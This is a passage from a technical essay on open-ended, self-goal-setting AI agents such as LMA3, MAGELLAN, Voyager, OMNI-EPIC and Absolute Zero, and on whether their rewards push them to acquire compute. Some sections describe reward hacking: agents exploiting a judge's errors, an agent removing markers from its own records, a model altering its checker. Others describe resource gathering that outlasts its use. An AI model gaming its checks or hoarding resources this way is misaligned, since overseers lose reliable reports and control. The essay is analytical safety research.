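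- Before an episode, it reads the record of the previous one and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already achieved. It proposes a harder goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list.
- After the episode, it reads the new record and describes up to ten things that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was aiming for them.
- It then reads the record again and decides whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, each of the smaller goals, and each of the ten descriptions.

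For each goal, the agent stores the shortest series of actions that has achieved it. To pursue a harder goal, it plays the stored series one after another and then acts at random, favouring rare actions. For the first 4,000 episodes, it practises only goals it has already achieved, so that it has something to build on.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goals, including "cook two red ingredients", "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". The comparison agent was limited to a hand-written list of 69 goals. Some of LMA3's goals are synonyms ("grab" and "pick up" count as different goals), so the number of separate skills is smaller than 9,000.

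Colas and colleagues also tested LMA3 on the 69 hand-written goals, which it had never been given. They searched its stored actions and found solutions for 98% of these goals, compared with 100% for the agent trained on them. A version of LMA3 without goal proposals also reached 98%.

The proposals added little to the variety of goals either. Colas and colleagues got a larger and more lasting effect by changing the prompt, replacing 11 simple examples of how to describe an episode ("roast a white onion") with 11 more abstract ones ("find out whether the keyholder has something on it"). Much of the new variety therefore came from how the agent described what it had done, and less from what it had set out to do. This means a developer can steer such a goal space with a handful of example sentences.

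LMA3's goal space in principle includes anything that language can express, but nearly all of its harder goals were recipes with different ingredients or properties, such as vegetarian or colourful, because a small kitchen offers little else. Colas and colleagues expect the environment to become the main bottleneck as agents get better at inventing and learning goals. Teodorescu and colleagues had expected much the same in 2022, writing that the limits of such an agent's world would also limit its language. Some agents get round this by generating their environments as well.

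### More goals than time to practise them

A goal space made of sentences can hold more goals than an agent has time to try. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Little-Zoo, a text world in which an agent grasps objects and uses them to grow plants and animals. Each goal pairs an instruction with a starting scene, which gives about 20 million combinations. Most are impossible because the scene lacks something the agent needs. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow plants first.

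The experiments used 25,000 of these goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent that picked goals at random for 500,000 episodes would try each goal about 20 times and spend only about 500 episodes on carnivores. It would succeed in at most a fifth of its episodes, however capable it became.

MAGELLAN chooses goals by learning progress, as CURIOUS and the Minecraft agent did, but it doesn't need a separate success record for each goal. It trains a small language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. Because the model treats similar sentences alike, a success at growing one plant also raises its prediction for others. MAGELLAN keeps earlier versions of the predictor and estimates learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the old and new predictions. The agent samples goals in proportion to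 this estimate, except for a share picked at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random and with two methods that estimate progress from the agent's own attempts. One method records progress for each goal, and the other records it for groups of goals that experts defined in advance, including one group for all the impossible goals. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category. The method with expert groups learned faster because it could ignore the impossible goals almost at once.

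Once an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time in every category, it can gain at most 0.1 points per attempt on achievable goals. Even a language model with only 248 million parameters can therefore come close to earning all the reward available from Little-Zoo's 20 million goals. There are so many goals mostly because objects can be arranged in different ways, and the goals only involve grasping things and making them grow. Gaven and colleagues warn against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

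### Keeping long goals learnable

Another obstacle is that goals take more time to learn as they get longer, so an agent may stop improving well before its reward saturates. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) assumes that goals and reward functions are given and focuses on making the harder goals learnable. Its agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a stone pickaxe. MAGELLAN chooses which goal the agent practises.

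In HERAKLES, a large language model, Mistral 7B, plans by choosing subgoals, and a much smaller network with about two million parameters carries them out. At first the planner can choose only single actions. When a plan succeeds, the small network trains on the whole series of actions, until it can achieve the goal without a plan. That goal then becomes a single step the planner can choose. After the agent has learned to place a table, for example, a plan for a pickaxe can start with "place table" instead of a long list of movements.

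Carta and colleagues compared HERAKLES with three other agents over 250,000 training steps. POAD is a language model that can choose only single actions, FuN sets its subgoals as points in a learned space instead of as sentences, and BOSS uses a fixed language model to combine skills it learned beforehand. All three improved faster than HERAKLES at first but levelled off after mastering easy goals. The hardest skill any BOSS run reached was placing a table, while HERAKLES got as far as making a stone pickaxe.

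The agents also received goals that weren't among the 17:

| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 92% | 88% | 73% | 80% |
| Collect 2 woods | 92% | 72% | 35% | 41% |
| Collect 4 woods | 91% | 55% | 8% | 7% |
| Make wood pickaxe (trained) | 47% | 37% | 11% | 75% |
| Make wood sword | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

HERAKLES kept almost all of its skill when the goal asked for four pieces of wood instead of one. POAD was better than HERAKLES at the pickaxe but couldn't transfer that skill to the sword. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for HERAKLES on the pickaxe and 37 on the sword.

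Wood is a resource, so acquiring resources is already an explicit goal for these agents. They earn reward for collecting wood even if they never build anything with it. The number in the goal sentence limits how much wood is worth collecting, because a fifth piece earns no extra reward under "collect 4 woods".

The objective in HERAKLES also penalises the use of compute. Each call to the planner discounts later reward by $\gamma^{c}$, as if $c$ steps had passed. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 and $c$ were 10, a success during the fifth call would count for about a third less than one during the first, before the ordinary discount for time. The planner therefore gains by making fewer calls and handing more of the work to the small network. The agent has this incentive to save compute only because Carta and colleagues wrote the penalty into the objective.

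### When nothing can score the goal

A goal is a pair, and a sentence supplies only its description. Without a goal-achievement function, an agent that sets itself "make the room feel friendlier" gets no reward, however friendly the room becomes. The four systems get their scoring from different places:

| System | Environment | Goals | What scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | Playground | 256 achievable | A reward function learned from the partner's descriptions |
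| LMA3 | CookingWorld | About 9,000 collected | A language model that reads the record of the episode |
| MAGELLAN | Little-Zoo | 25,000, from about 20 million | A check built into the environment |
| HERAKLES | Crafter | 17 | Reward functions given with the goals |

MAGELLAN and HERAKLES use reliable scoring that someone had to write. In IMAGINE and LMA3, a trained model determines whether a goal has been achieved, so the goal space is limited instead to goals the model can recognise.

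IMAGINE's judge had an F1 score of 0.98 on the partner's sentences it was trained on and 0.64 on the new test sentences. F1 is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both false alarms and misses. The judge did badly on "flower", a word missing from its training, so adding "grasp red flower" to the list of goals by hand would not have given the agent a reliable reward to learn from.

Colas and colleagues describe similar limits in two agents that preceded LMA3. ELLM uses a language model to suggest goals and rewards the agent when another program's description of its behaviour resembles the suggestion, so it can reward only what that program can describe. MineDojo, an agent for Minecraft, scores success with a model that handles only a narrow range of short-term goals. In both cases, the goal generator could suggest a much wider range of goals without increasing the number the agent could be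 rewarded for.

LMA3's judge can be given any sentence as a goal, but it sees only the text of the episode. It always gives an answer, so the agent gets unreliable rewards for goals outside the judge's competence. Colas and colleagues compared the judge's decisions on 100 episodes with human labels and found that it accepted 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. The false acceptance rate is based on only about four mistakes in 44 failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

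A 9% error rate matters much more for hard goals. If the agent truly succeeds with probability $p$, the share of its rewarded attempts that are really failures is

$$\frac{0.09\,(1-p)}{0.91\,p+0.09\,(1-p)}.$$

When the agent succeeds half the time, 9% of its rewards are for failures that the judge wrongly accepted. The share rises to 47% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, and to 91% when it succeeds 1% of the time, so an agent just starting on a difficult goal would learn mostly from the judge's mistakes. LMA3 makes this worse by storing only the shortest series of actions for each goal, so a short series that the judge wrongly accepts replaces a longer one that works.

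With the same error rates, an agent that always fails still earns 0.09 points per attempt and one that always succeeds earns 0.91, so capability can add only 0.82 points instead of a full point. An agent that already succeeds every time could gain up to 0.09 more by learning which records the judge rejects and avoiding them. If the judge's mistakes are random, the agent can't learn to avoid them. If they follow a pattern, such as a preference for records that announce success, the agent has a reason to keep improving at something other than the goal. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment similarly reached the maximum score by removing the markers from its own records.

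### "Obtain more compute" as a goal

Previously, acquiring compute benefited an agent only if the compute raised its reward for other goals. The 50-step upgrade, for example, increased total reward only in episodes longer than 300 steps. If the goal is to get the upgrade and success earns one point, the agent benefits from getting it in a 60-step episode too, even if the extra compute is useless for anything else. In this sense, the claim that language turns acquisition into a direct goal is right. But a sentence stating that goal has this effect only if the agent samples it, can carry it out, and is scored for doing so.

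IMAGINE could never sample a goal about compute, because no one in Playground uses the word. MAGELLAN and HERAKLES are given their goals, so they could sample one about compute only if someone had included it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often restrict the goal space to a subset of language suited to the task, so that every goal is valid and executable. They have a language model write a function that generates goals for Crafter, an environment that doesn't include compute.

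LMA3 is the best candidate for producing a goal such as "obtain more compute", since ChatGPT generates its goals and knows the word "compute". But the prompt contains a record of a kitchen and a list of things the agent has done there, and ChatGPT has to build new goals from that list. That goal would be unlikely to come up unless something in the record suggested it. Even if it did, an agent that sampled evenly from 9,000 goals would try it about once in a run of 10,000 episodes.

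Sampling goals by learning progress can change that share considerably. A sampler like MAGELLAN's would rarely pick the goal while the agent had no way to get compute, pick it more often if a button that provides compute appeared, and pick it less often once the agent had mastered the button.

The sentence also doesn't give the agent any new actions. CookingWorld has 143 possible actions, and none of them acts on a processor. An agent with a shell already has such actions, so a sentence in its prompt could be enough to turn compute from a possible means into a goal.

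Qi and colleagues also use goals to filter actions. A language model marks which actions are relevant to the current goal, and the method blocks most of the others during the middle of training. If the goal is "lift the red block", the filter might remove a button that provides compute, even if pressing it would help, whereas the button would be the obvious action to keep if the goal were "obtain more compute". The filter therefore makes the agent less likely to acquire compute as a means to another goal, and more likely to acquire it when told to.

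A reliable check, outside the agent's control, would count the processors available to the agent before and after the episode. A judge like LMA3's would receive only text, and might accept a printed line that says the agent now has eight processors. If so, the agent would learn to print that line, which requires no additional compute.

With a reliable check, the wording determines how much compute the agent has reason to get. Suppose an agent starts with four processors, keeps any that it gains from one episode to the next, and succeeds every time:

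| Goal | What earns reward | Processors after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| "Have at least eight processors" | One point for eight or more at the end | 8 |
| "Obtain one more processor" | One point for having more than at the start | 104 |
| "Have as many processors as possible" | More reward for every processor | As many as it can get |

The reward for the first goal stops increasing at eight processors. The last goal has no limit on difficulty, like "walk as fast as possible". "Obtain one more processor" gives at most one point per episode, but the agent has to keep acquiring processors to keep earning it. A goal space containing only this goal would be bounded in scope and number, yet would still give the agent a reason to acquire compute in every episode. If the environment took the extra processor away after each episode, this goal would never lead the agent to hold more than five.

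A goal about the agent's own abilities, such as "Raise your success rate at stacking by ten percentage points," works differently. It needs a score that tracks the agent's success rate, which MAGELLAN estimates but uses only to choose goals. An agent that starts at zero can achieve this goal ten times before it reaches 100%. After that, it can achieve the goal again only if its success rate first falls.

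## Goals and environments that the agent generates itself

An agent's success rate on one skill cannot exceed 100%, but the agent could keep improving if it always had another skill to work on. Some agents generate new goals as they learn, and a few also generate the environments in which they practise. The caps on reward described so far apply to the goals an agent has at one moment. A growing goal space removes them only if the new goals are harder than the old ones and the agent is rewarded for pursuing the hard ones.

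### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call a process open-ended if it never runs out of new things to produce. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally for any process that generates items, such as goals, over time. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at every moment, it will later generate something the observer finds new. The observer can be a person or a program with its own measure of novelty. An open-ended process must therefore generate infinitely many different items, so an agent that cycles forever through the same 100 goals isn't open-ended.

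Nobody can watch a process forever, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many different goals an agent has met and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it flattens towards a fixed number. The logarithmic case is hard to recognise in practice, because a logarithmic curve that reaches 1,000 goals after a million episodes rises by only about 50 over the next million.

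New goals don't have to be harder. One example in the paper is counting to larger and larger numbers, where an agent that has learned to count needs only more time. In another, a robot with a top speed of 10 km/h aims for 9 km/h, then 9.9, then 9.99, and so on, all of which it can already reach. Similarly, the arm that mastered its table with 225 placements could keep choosing new target positions forever without needing any more precision.

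Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't imply any progress in performance. To exclude the trivial cases, they suggest that the observer accept only interestingly new goals, or that a second open-ended process generate new goal spaces, as in the meta-diversity proposal by Etcheverry and colleagues.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement, which is that the observer can learn from what the system produces. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

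$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so an observer who stopped learning at time $t$ would always have something less predictable ahead. The system is learnable if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$, which means that seeing more items always improves the prediction.

A television that shows random noise is learnable but not novel, because an observer who has worked out the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. Repeatedly switching it to channels with arbitrary new statistics makes it novel, but then it is no longer learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Counting isn't novel either, since an observer who has learned the rule can predict every later number.

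Even with both requirements, the definition concerns the observer's predictions, not the capabilities of whatever produces the items. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. The reader may find the series open-ended until their memory is full, although all the articles existed from the start and whatever produces the series has not become more capable. So a system can be open-ended for an observer without having any reason to acquire resources.

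### A ladder of goals

Suppose the robot arm's goals do get harder, so that goal $k$ requires $k$ units of some resource, such as extra motors. The arm earns one point the first time it achieves each goal. Acquiring a unit subtracts 0.01 points, and the arm keeps the unit. Each new unit lets the arm achieve one more goal, for a net gain of 0.99 points.

If the ladder has 50 rungs, the arm adds 50 units and stops, because with a 51st it would lose 0.01 points and earn nothing. If the ladder has no top, each unit brings a net gain of 0.99 points, so the arm never has a reason to stop. Each goal is worth at most one point and needs only a finite number of units, so the drive to add units is unbounded only because there is always another goal.

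Rising penalties can stop the arm on an endless ladder. Suppose the penalty for unit $k$ is $0.01k$ points, perhaps because the arm uses up the supplies that are easiest to get first. The penalty is then 0.5 points for the 50th unit and one point for the 100th, which cancels the point that the unit earns. The arm stops at 99 or 100 units, with a total of 49.5 points either way.

The agent's incentive to expand its capabilities also depends on how its rewards are combined across goals. In many of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, the agent draws each goal from a distribution over the whole space, so it maximises its average reward over all goals. On a ladder with $K$ equally likely rungs, one more unit raises this average by only $1/K$. With 50 rungs, a unit is worth 0.02 points for a single attempt, and the arm adds all 50. With 200 rungs, a unit is worth 0.005 points, which is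 less than the arm must give up to get it, so the arm adds none.

| Ladder | Reward | Cost of unit $k$ | Units worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rungs | 1 point per new rung | 0.01 | 50 |
| Endless | 1 point per new rung | 0.01 | No limit |
| Endless | 1 point per new rung | 0.01$k$ | 99 or 100 |
| 50 rungs | Average over all rungs | 0.01 | 50 |
| 200 rungs | Average over all rungs | 0.01 | 0 |

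An arm with $N$ attempts left can use each unit $N$ times, so a unit adds $N/K$ points and is worth acquiring as long as there are fewer than 100 goals per remaining attempt. If the goal space grows while the arm's remaining time shrinks, each further unit is worth less than the one before. Adding goals can therefore weaken the incentive to acquire resources when the reward is averaged.

### Voyager and the Minecraft tools

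Minecraft's tools progress from wood through stone and iron to diamond. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early agent that sets its own goals in the game. The agent is now mainly of historical interest, but later systems have kept much of its design.

The language model GPT-4 generates Voyager's goals. Its prompt includes an instruction to discover "as many diverse things as possible", the agent's possessions and surroundings, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 proposes a task of suitable difficulty and writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 revises it using the error messages, for up to four rounds. GPT-4 also checks, using a separate prompt, whether the agent has completed the task. If so, Voyager adds the program to a skill library, where later programs can call it.

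GPT-4's weights never change, so all of Voyager's learning takes place in this library. Adding to it is a mild form of self-modification, since the agent's own actions change its tools. Voyager has no competence reward in the strict sense, because no model is trained on the result of the check.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents Wang and colleagues tested. It made iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one, after 102 rounds. Without the skill library, Voyager still made iron tools, but its item count tended to level off later in the run. Replacing GPT-4's proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items by 93%, because some tasks are too hard when attempted in the wrong order. Removing the check on whether a task had succeeded cut it by 73%.

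Voyager's item count was still growing when the experiment reached its fixed number of rounds. Wang and colleagues also point to cost, since GPT-4 was 15 times as expensive as GPT-3.5. The count could not have grown forever anyway, because Minecraft has a fixed set of items. A few of the proposed goals were impossible, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

### Writing the environment as well as the goal

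Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, tried to remove the limit that a fixed environment sets. In their system, language models write the environments as Python code for a physics simulator, and a simulated robot modelled on R2D2 learns to act in them. The robot has six actions: going forwards or backwards, turning left or right, jumping and doing nothing. The system repeats this cycle:

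1. A language model reads a selection of similar tasks from an archive, including failures, and proposes a new one that should be interesting and learnable.
2. A language model writes the code for the simulated world, for the reward and for a separate test of success.
3. Another prompt compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
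5. If the robot succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model modifies the task, and after a set number of attempts the task joins the archive as a failure.

In one run, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. The robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the generator combined the two, and the robot learned to cross that bridge as well. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the generator left the pushing out of later platform tasks.

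The most impressive run produced 200 tasks, with moving platforms, buttons and levers that weren't in the three starting examples. But Faldor and colleagues trained no robots in that run and assumed that each task was solvable. The run is evidence that the generator can keep producing different tasks, but not that a robot could keep learning to solve them.

For the runs with training, the measure was the number of tasks that the system created and solved and that a language model judged interesting compared with earlier ones. This number kept rising for as long as the budget allowed the system to run. The system also uses a language model to select interesting tasks, so the measure partly tests whether two similar models agree.

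The success tests were not very reliable either. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would disagree with about six of the 22 verdicts in the run above.

The set of tasks in OMNI-EPIC kept growing without visibly levelling off until the runs ended for lack of compute. But each task had its own specialist policy, and Faldor and colleagues didn't test whether these policies together amount to a single, more capable agent.

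### An agent that chose calculators

Voyager and OMNI-EPIC both depend on being prompted for variety. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave more freedom to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. It could read, write and list files in the folder that held its own code, and save notes to a file that persisted between runs. If a user set no task, the agent proposed one, solved it and stored a summary.

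Over several unsupervised runs, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for square numbers. These are common exercises in programming courses, so they appear often in the text that language models learn from. The agent solved its chosen tasks very well. It could have set itself almost any programming task, but it chose only from a narrow and easy range.

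The agent also repeated itself, which Nachkov and colleagues trace to several causes. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and so proposed the same one again. When the prompt encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck reading the same files. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt told it to store each task with the action it took and the outcome. Users could also steer it towards something new, but the effect soon faded because it didn't save their feedback.

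This agent received no reward for success and wasn't trained during the experiment, so its preference for easy tasks can't have come from an incentive. The better explanation is that the model was imitating its training text. The study is small and qualitative, and a larger model might repeat itself less. Nachkov and colleagues expect that training could teach a model to choose better tasks, but training that rewarded only success could make the problem worse.

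### Why success alone favours easy goals

On the ladder, the arm earned a point only the first time it achieved each goal. Suppose instead that it chooses a goal for each attempt and earns a point for every success, including repeats. With 1,000 attempts ahead, its best plan is to buy one unit and achieve goal 1 every time, for a total of 999.99 points. It has no reason to buy a second unit, whether the ladder has 50 rungs or infinitely many. If success is uncertain, the arm has even more reason to choose easy goals, because harder ones usually fail more often.

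Designers can counter this by rewarding signed progress, which gives at most one point per goal in total. The arm then has an incentive to move on to harder goals again.

An agent that writes its own goals can exploit a progress reward. If it keeps a separate record for each goal and every record starts at zero, it can earn a full point by rewording a goal it can already achieve. A predictor like MAGELLAN's, which gives similar sentences similar success rates, would close most of this loophole.

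Another solution is to reward the choice of difficult goals. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model to write programming puzzles and solve them. In each puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. It started with only one example program, which returns its input unchanged.

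The model earns one point for a correct answer. For proposing a puzzle, it earns nothing if its own attempts to solve the puzzle all succeed or all fail, and $1-\bar r$ otherwise, where $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The two rewards apply to separate outputs, so the model can't make up for a low reward for proposing a puzzle with the points it earns by solving it.

The best puzzle for the proposer is one that the solver usually gets wrong. If the solver's true success rate on a puzzle is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the proposer can expect

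$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n.$$

The second term subtracts the probability that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a puzzle that the solver gets right 90% of the time earns the proposer 0.10 points, one at 50% earns 0.50, and one at 25% earns 0.65. A puzzle at 1% earns only 0.07, because the solver will probably fail every time. The reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%. With 100 attempts, it would be highest at about 5%, so letting the solver make more attempts rewards the proposer for writing harder puzzles.

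Nothing in this scheme pays the model for repeating easy puzzles, and Python checks the answers. Zhao and colleagues applied it to three sizes of the same coding model and tested the results on benchmarks written by other people. The scores average coding and mathematics:

| Model size (parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

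On tests similar to the training puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off. All three used the same method, so the smallest model's size is the most likely reason it stopped improving.

### Running to stay in place

Rewarding the proposer for puzzles that are difficult relative to the solver's ability keeps the solver from saturating. If the proposer always finds puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, the solver still has about three quarters of its possible reward left to gain, so each training step keeps pushing it towards greater capability.

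An agent that plans ahead may have much less reason to acquire an upgrade if the proposer makes puzzles harder as the agent improves. Suppose an upgrade would raise the agent's success rate from 25% to 50%. With a fixed goal space, the agent would earn 25 extra points in every 100 attempts for as long as it ran. With a proposer that adjusts, that advantage might shrink steadily to zero over the first 100 attempts, so the upgrade would be worth about 12.5 points in total, however long the agent ran. The agent would have to keep upgrading to stay ahead of its own puzzles, and each upgrade would be worthwhile only if acquiring it meant giving up less than 12.5 points.

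Rewarding absolute difficulty would have a different effect. If achieving goal $k$ earned $k$ points, every extra unit of ability would add a point to every later attempt, and an arm with 1,000 attempts would give up as many as 1,000 points to gain each unit. If the ladder of goals were endless and each unit required giving up the same number of points, the arm would never stop expanding its ability. A reward meant to keep an agent from settling for easy goals can therefore be capped or uncapped, depending on whether it measures difficulty against the agent's current ability or on a fixed scale.

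### Self-generated training in 2025 and 2026

Later systems also use a proposer and a solver but change what the proposer bases its tasks on. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, whose proposer generates tasks from a few human-written examples. The solver attempts the tasks, and a filter keeps both generated and human-written tasks of medium difficulty. The human examples keep the tasks relevant but also tie the goal space to what people wrote.

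The goal space for search agents, which answer questions by looking things up, loosened within a year. According to *SearchMaster* (2026), an early method called Search Self-Play had the proposer write questions leading to answers from a predefined set, which limited the number of goals. Dr. Zero, a later system, lets the proposer write questions from its own searches and rewards it according to how often the solver succeeds. *SearchMaster* warns that some generated questions only look as if they need several searches, so a proposer can appear to be posing harder questions while the solver uses the same skill as before.

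In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver both improved substantially in the first phase of training. The solver learned its core skills early and then made small refinements, while the length and variety of the proposer's output fluctuated. After the second round, the results depended on model size. The continued gains in the early rounds support the claim that such systems can train themselves, but the later rounds give little evidence that they can do so indefinitely.

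*MM-Zero* (2026) reports steadier growth for models that work with images. An eight-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. The gain per round didn't shrink and the paper reports no saturation, but five rounds is a short run.

### What would have to keep growing

Nachkov and colleagues write that there is no absolute open-endedness, because every system is limited by its architecture, objectives and environment. On this view, an agent that generates its own goals is no longer bounded by a fixed set of goals, but it has several other limits that are harder to see. The generator tends to propose goals that resemble its training data, and Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that OMNI-EPIC does so too. The judge may also be unable to score some goals. For example, Zhao and colleagues have no simple way to check programs with random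 output, so they accept only programs that give the same output every time, which they test by running each one twice.

An agent can stop gaining new abilities even in an enormous environment. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues report that its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits on the range of tasks and the size of its network. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about a month, and think that with ten times the compute it would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. POET, an older system that changes the terrain as its agents learn to cross it, will level off once an agent can cross every terrain its parameters can describe.

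But all these things can grow as well. AdA handled a wider range of situations when it had a larger network or a larger set of tasks. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as an environment, since it is vast and people keep adding to it. Faldor and colleagues would let OMNI-EPIC write any code, including code that installs or modifies simulators. Python can express any computation, so in principle OMNI-EPIC could then create any environment that a computer can simulate.

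This reply works well against the claim that generated goals must stay within a particular boundary. It is weaker as an argument that the agent will keep expanding its capabilities indefinitely. If each additional skill takes more compute than the one before, the agent may stop gaining skills even though there are always more goals. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure how the compute needed per skill changes.

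It also matters whether the agent that earns the reward can itself enlarge the goal space. In OMNI-EPIC (Faldor et al.), the language model that writes the code receives no reward, and the robot that receives the reward can only move and jump. If the language model could install software, it could reach much more of the computer, but the robot still couldn't.

The model in Absolute Zero both proposes tasks and solves them. It writes programs that run on a real computer and is trained on the resulting rewards. The score depends on the solver's answers, so a program that found extra processors wouldn't raise it, but one that could alter the checker might. Zhao and colleagues reject programs that use certain sensitive packages, including one for handling files, because these could damage the environment where the programs run. Allowing any code would widen the model's goal space but also remove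 this barrier.

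## Whether a trained agent's motives keep to the limits of its reward

Training a model on a reward, as Absolute Zero does, adjusts its policy until it earns a lot of reward in the situations that come up during training. This doesn't make the reward the model's aim. The trained agent pursues whatever motive it learned, and several different motives can earn exactly the same reward in those situations.

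Suppose two robot arms each need three batteries to place all their blocks, and every room they train in contains exactly three. One learns to collect as many batteries as the job requires, and the other learns to collect every battery it sees. Both earn the maximum reward. They behave differently only when an engineer moves them to a room with 300 batteries, where collecting more than three still earns no extra reward.

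### What a reward does to a policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what training shapes a system to do from any goal the system itself pursues. Training shapes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier only turns a picture into a label and generally doesn't search for anything. A network could also learn to search, for example by comparing several plans and choosing the one that scores best by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of what the network's own objective will be and how to align it.

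"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer, and a cap on reward could be one of those lost. The arm's goal-achievement function never returns more than 1, but if the arm learned an internal objective that counted batteries, that objective would have no maximum.

Turner, the first author of the theorems on power, makes a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On his account, a reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the agent need not come to value the reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. A robot arm that was a reward optimizer would hold a photograph of a tidy table in front of its camera. Training has not strengthened this behavior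 in an arm that has only ever earned reward by moving blocks.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it has earned. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong question, reports Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. The method matters for an agent such as PlaNet, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use as an illustration in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. PlaNet learns one model that predicts what its actions will do and another that predicts reward, and it picks the series of actions with the highest predicted reward. If its reward model has learned that a fourth battery adds no reward, its choices will reflect that cap.

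Many policy-gradient methods compare the reward $r$ with the reward $b$ the agent expected, and change the probability of the action it took in proportion to $r-b$. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 1 for each success. Once it succeeds at every attempt, $r$ and $b$ are both 1, so training stops changing the policy. Any habit that doesn't lower the reward, such as picking up spare batteries, stays in place. A bounded reward therefore doesn't guarantee a bounded motive, though the arm may just as well have learned to take three batteries and stop.

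### How gathering could outlast its use

An agent with many goals could learn to gather too much in the following way:

1. Training samples one goal after another, and the same resource raises the chance of success for most of them.
2. Each success strengthens the actions that came before it, including gathering. Because one network serves every goal, gathering becomes more likely whichever goal is active.
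3. For the few goals where the resource is useless, gathering wastes a little time, so training pushes against it only weakly.
4. Resources are scarce throughout training. The agent never holds more than it can use, so it never learns when to stop.
5. After training, the agent works somewhere with plenty of resources and goes on gathering.

Suppose a battery adds 0.2 to the arm's success rate for nine out of ten equally likely goals, and for the tenth, fetching it only wastes time worth 0.01 points. An arm that always fetches a battery gains $0.9\times0.2-0.1\times0.01=0.179$ points per attempt, while one that skips it for the tenth goal gains 0.18. Noise in training can easily hide a difference of 0.001 points, so the arm may never learn to make the exception.

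Ngo and colleagues predict something similar for much more capable systems. As a rule of thumb, they say, a policy is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training on them could consistently reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. They compare this with people, who evolved to seek social approval because it was correlated with reproductive success.

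### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a simple version of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for something other than the goal it was trained on. Their agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up a key by reaching it, and opens a chest by reaching it while holding a key, which uses up that key. It earns reward only for opening chests.

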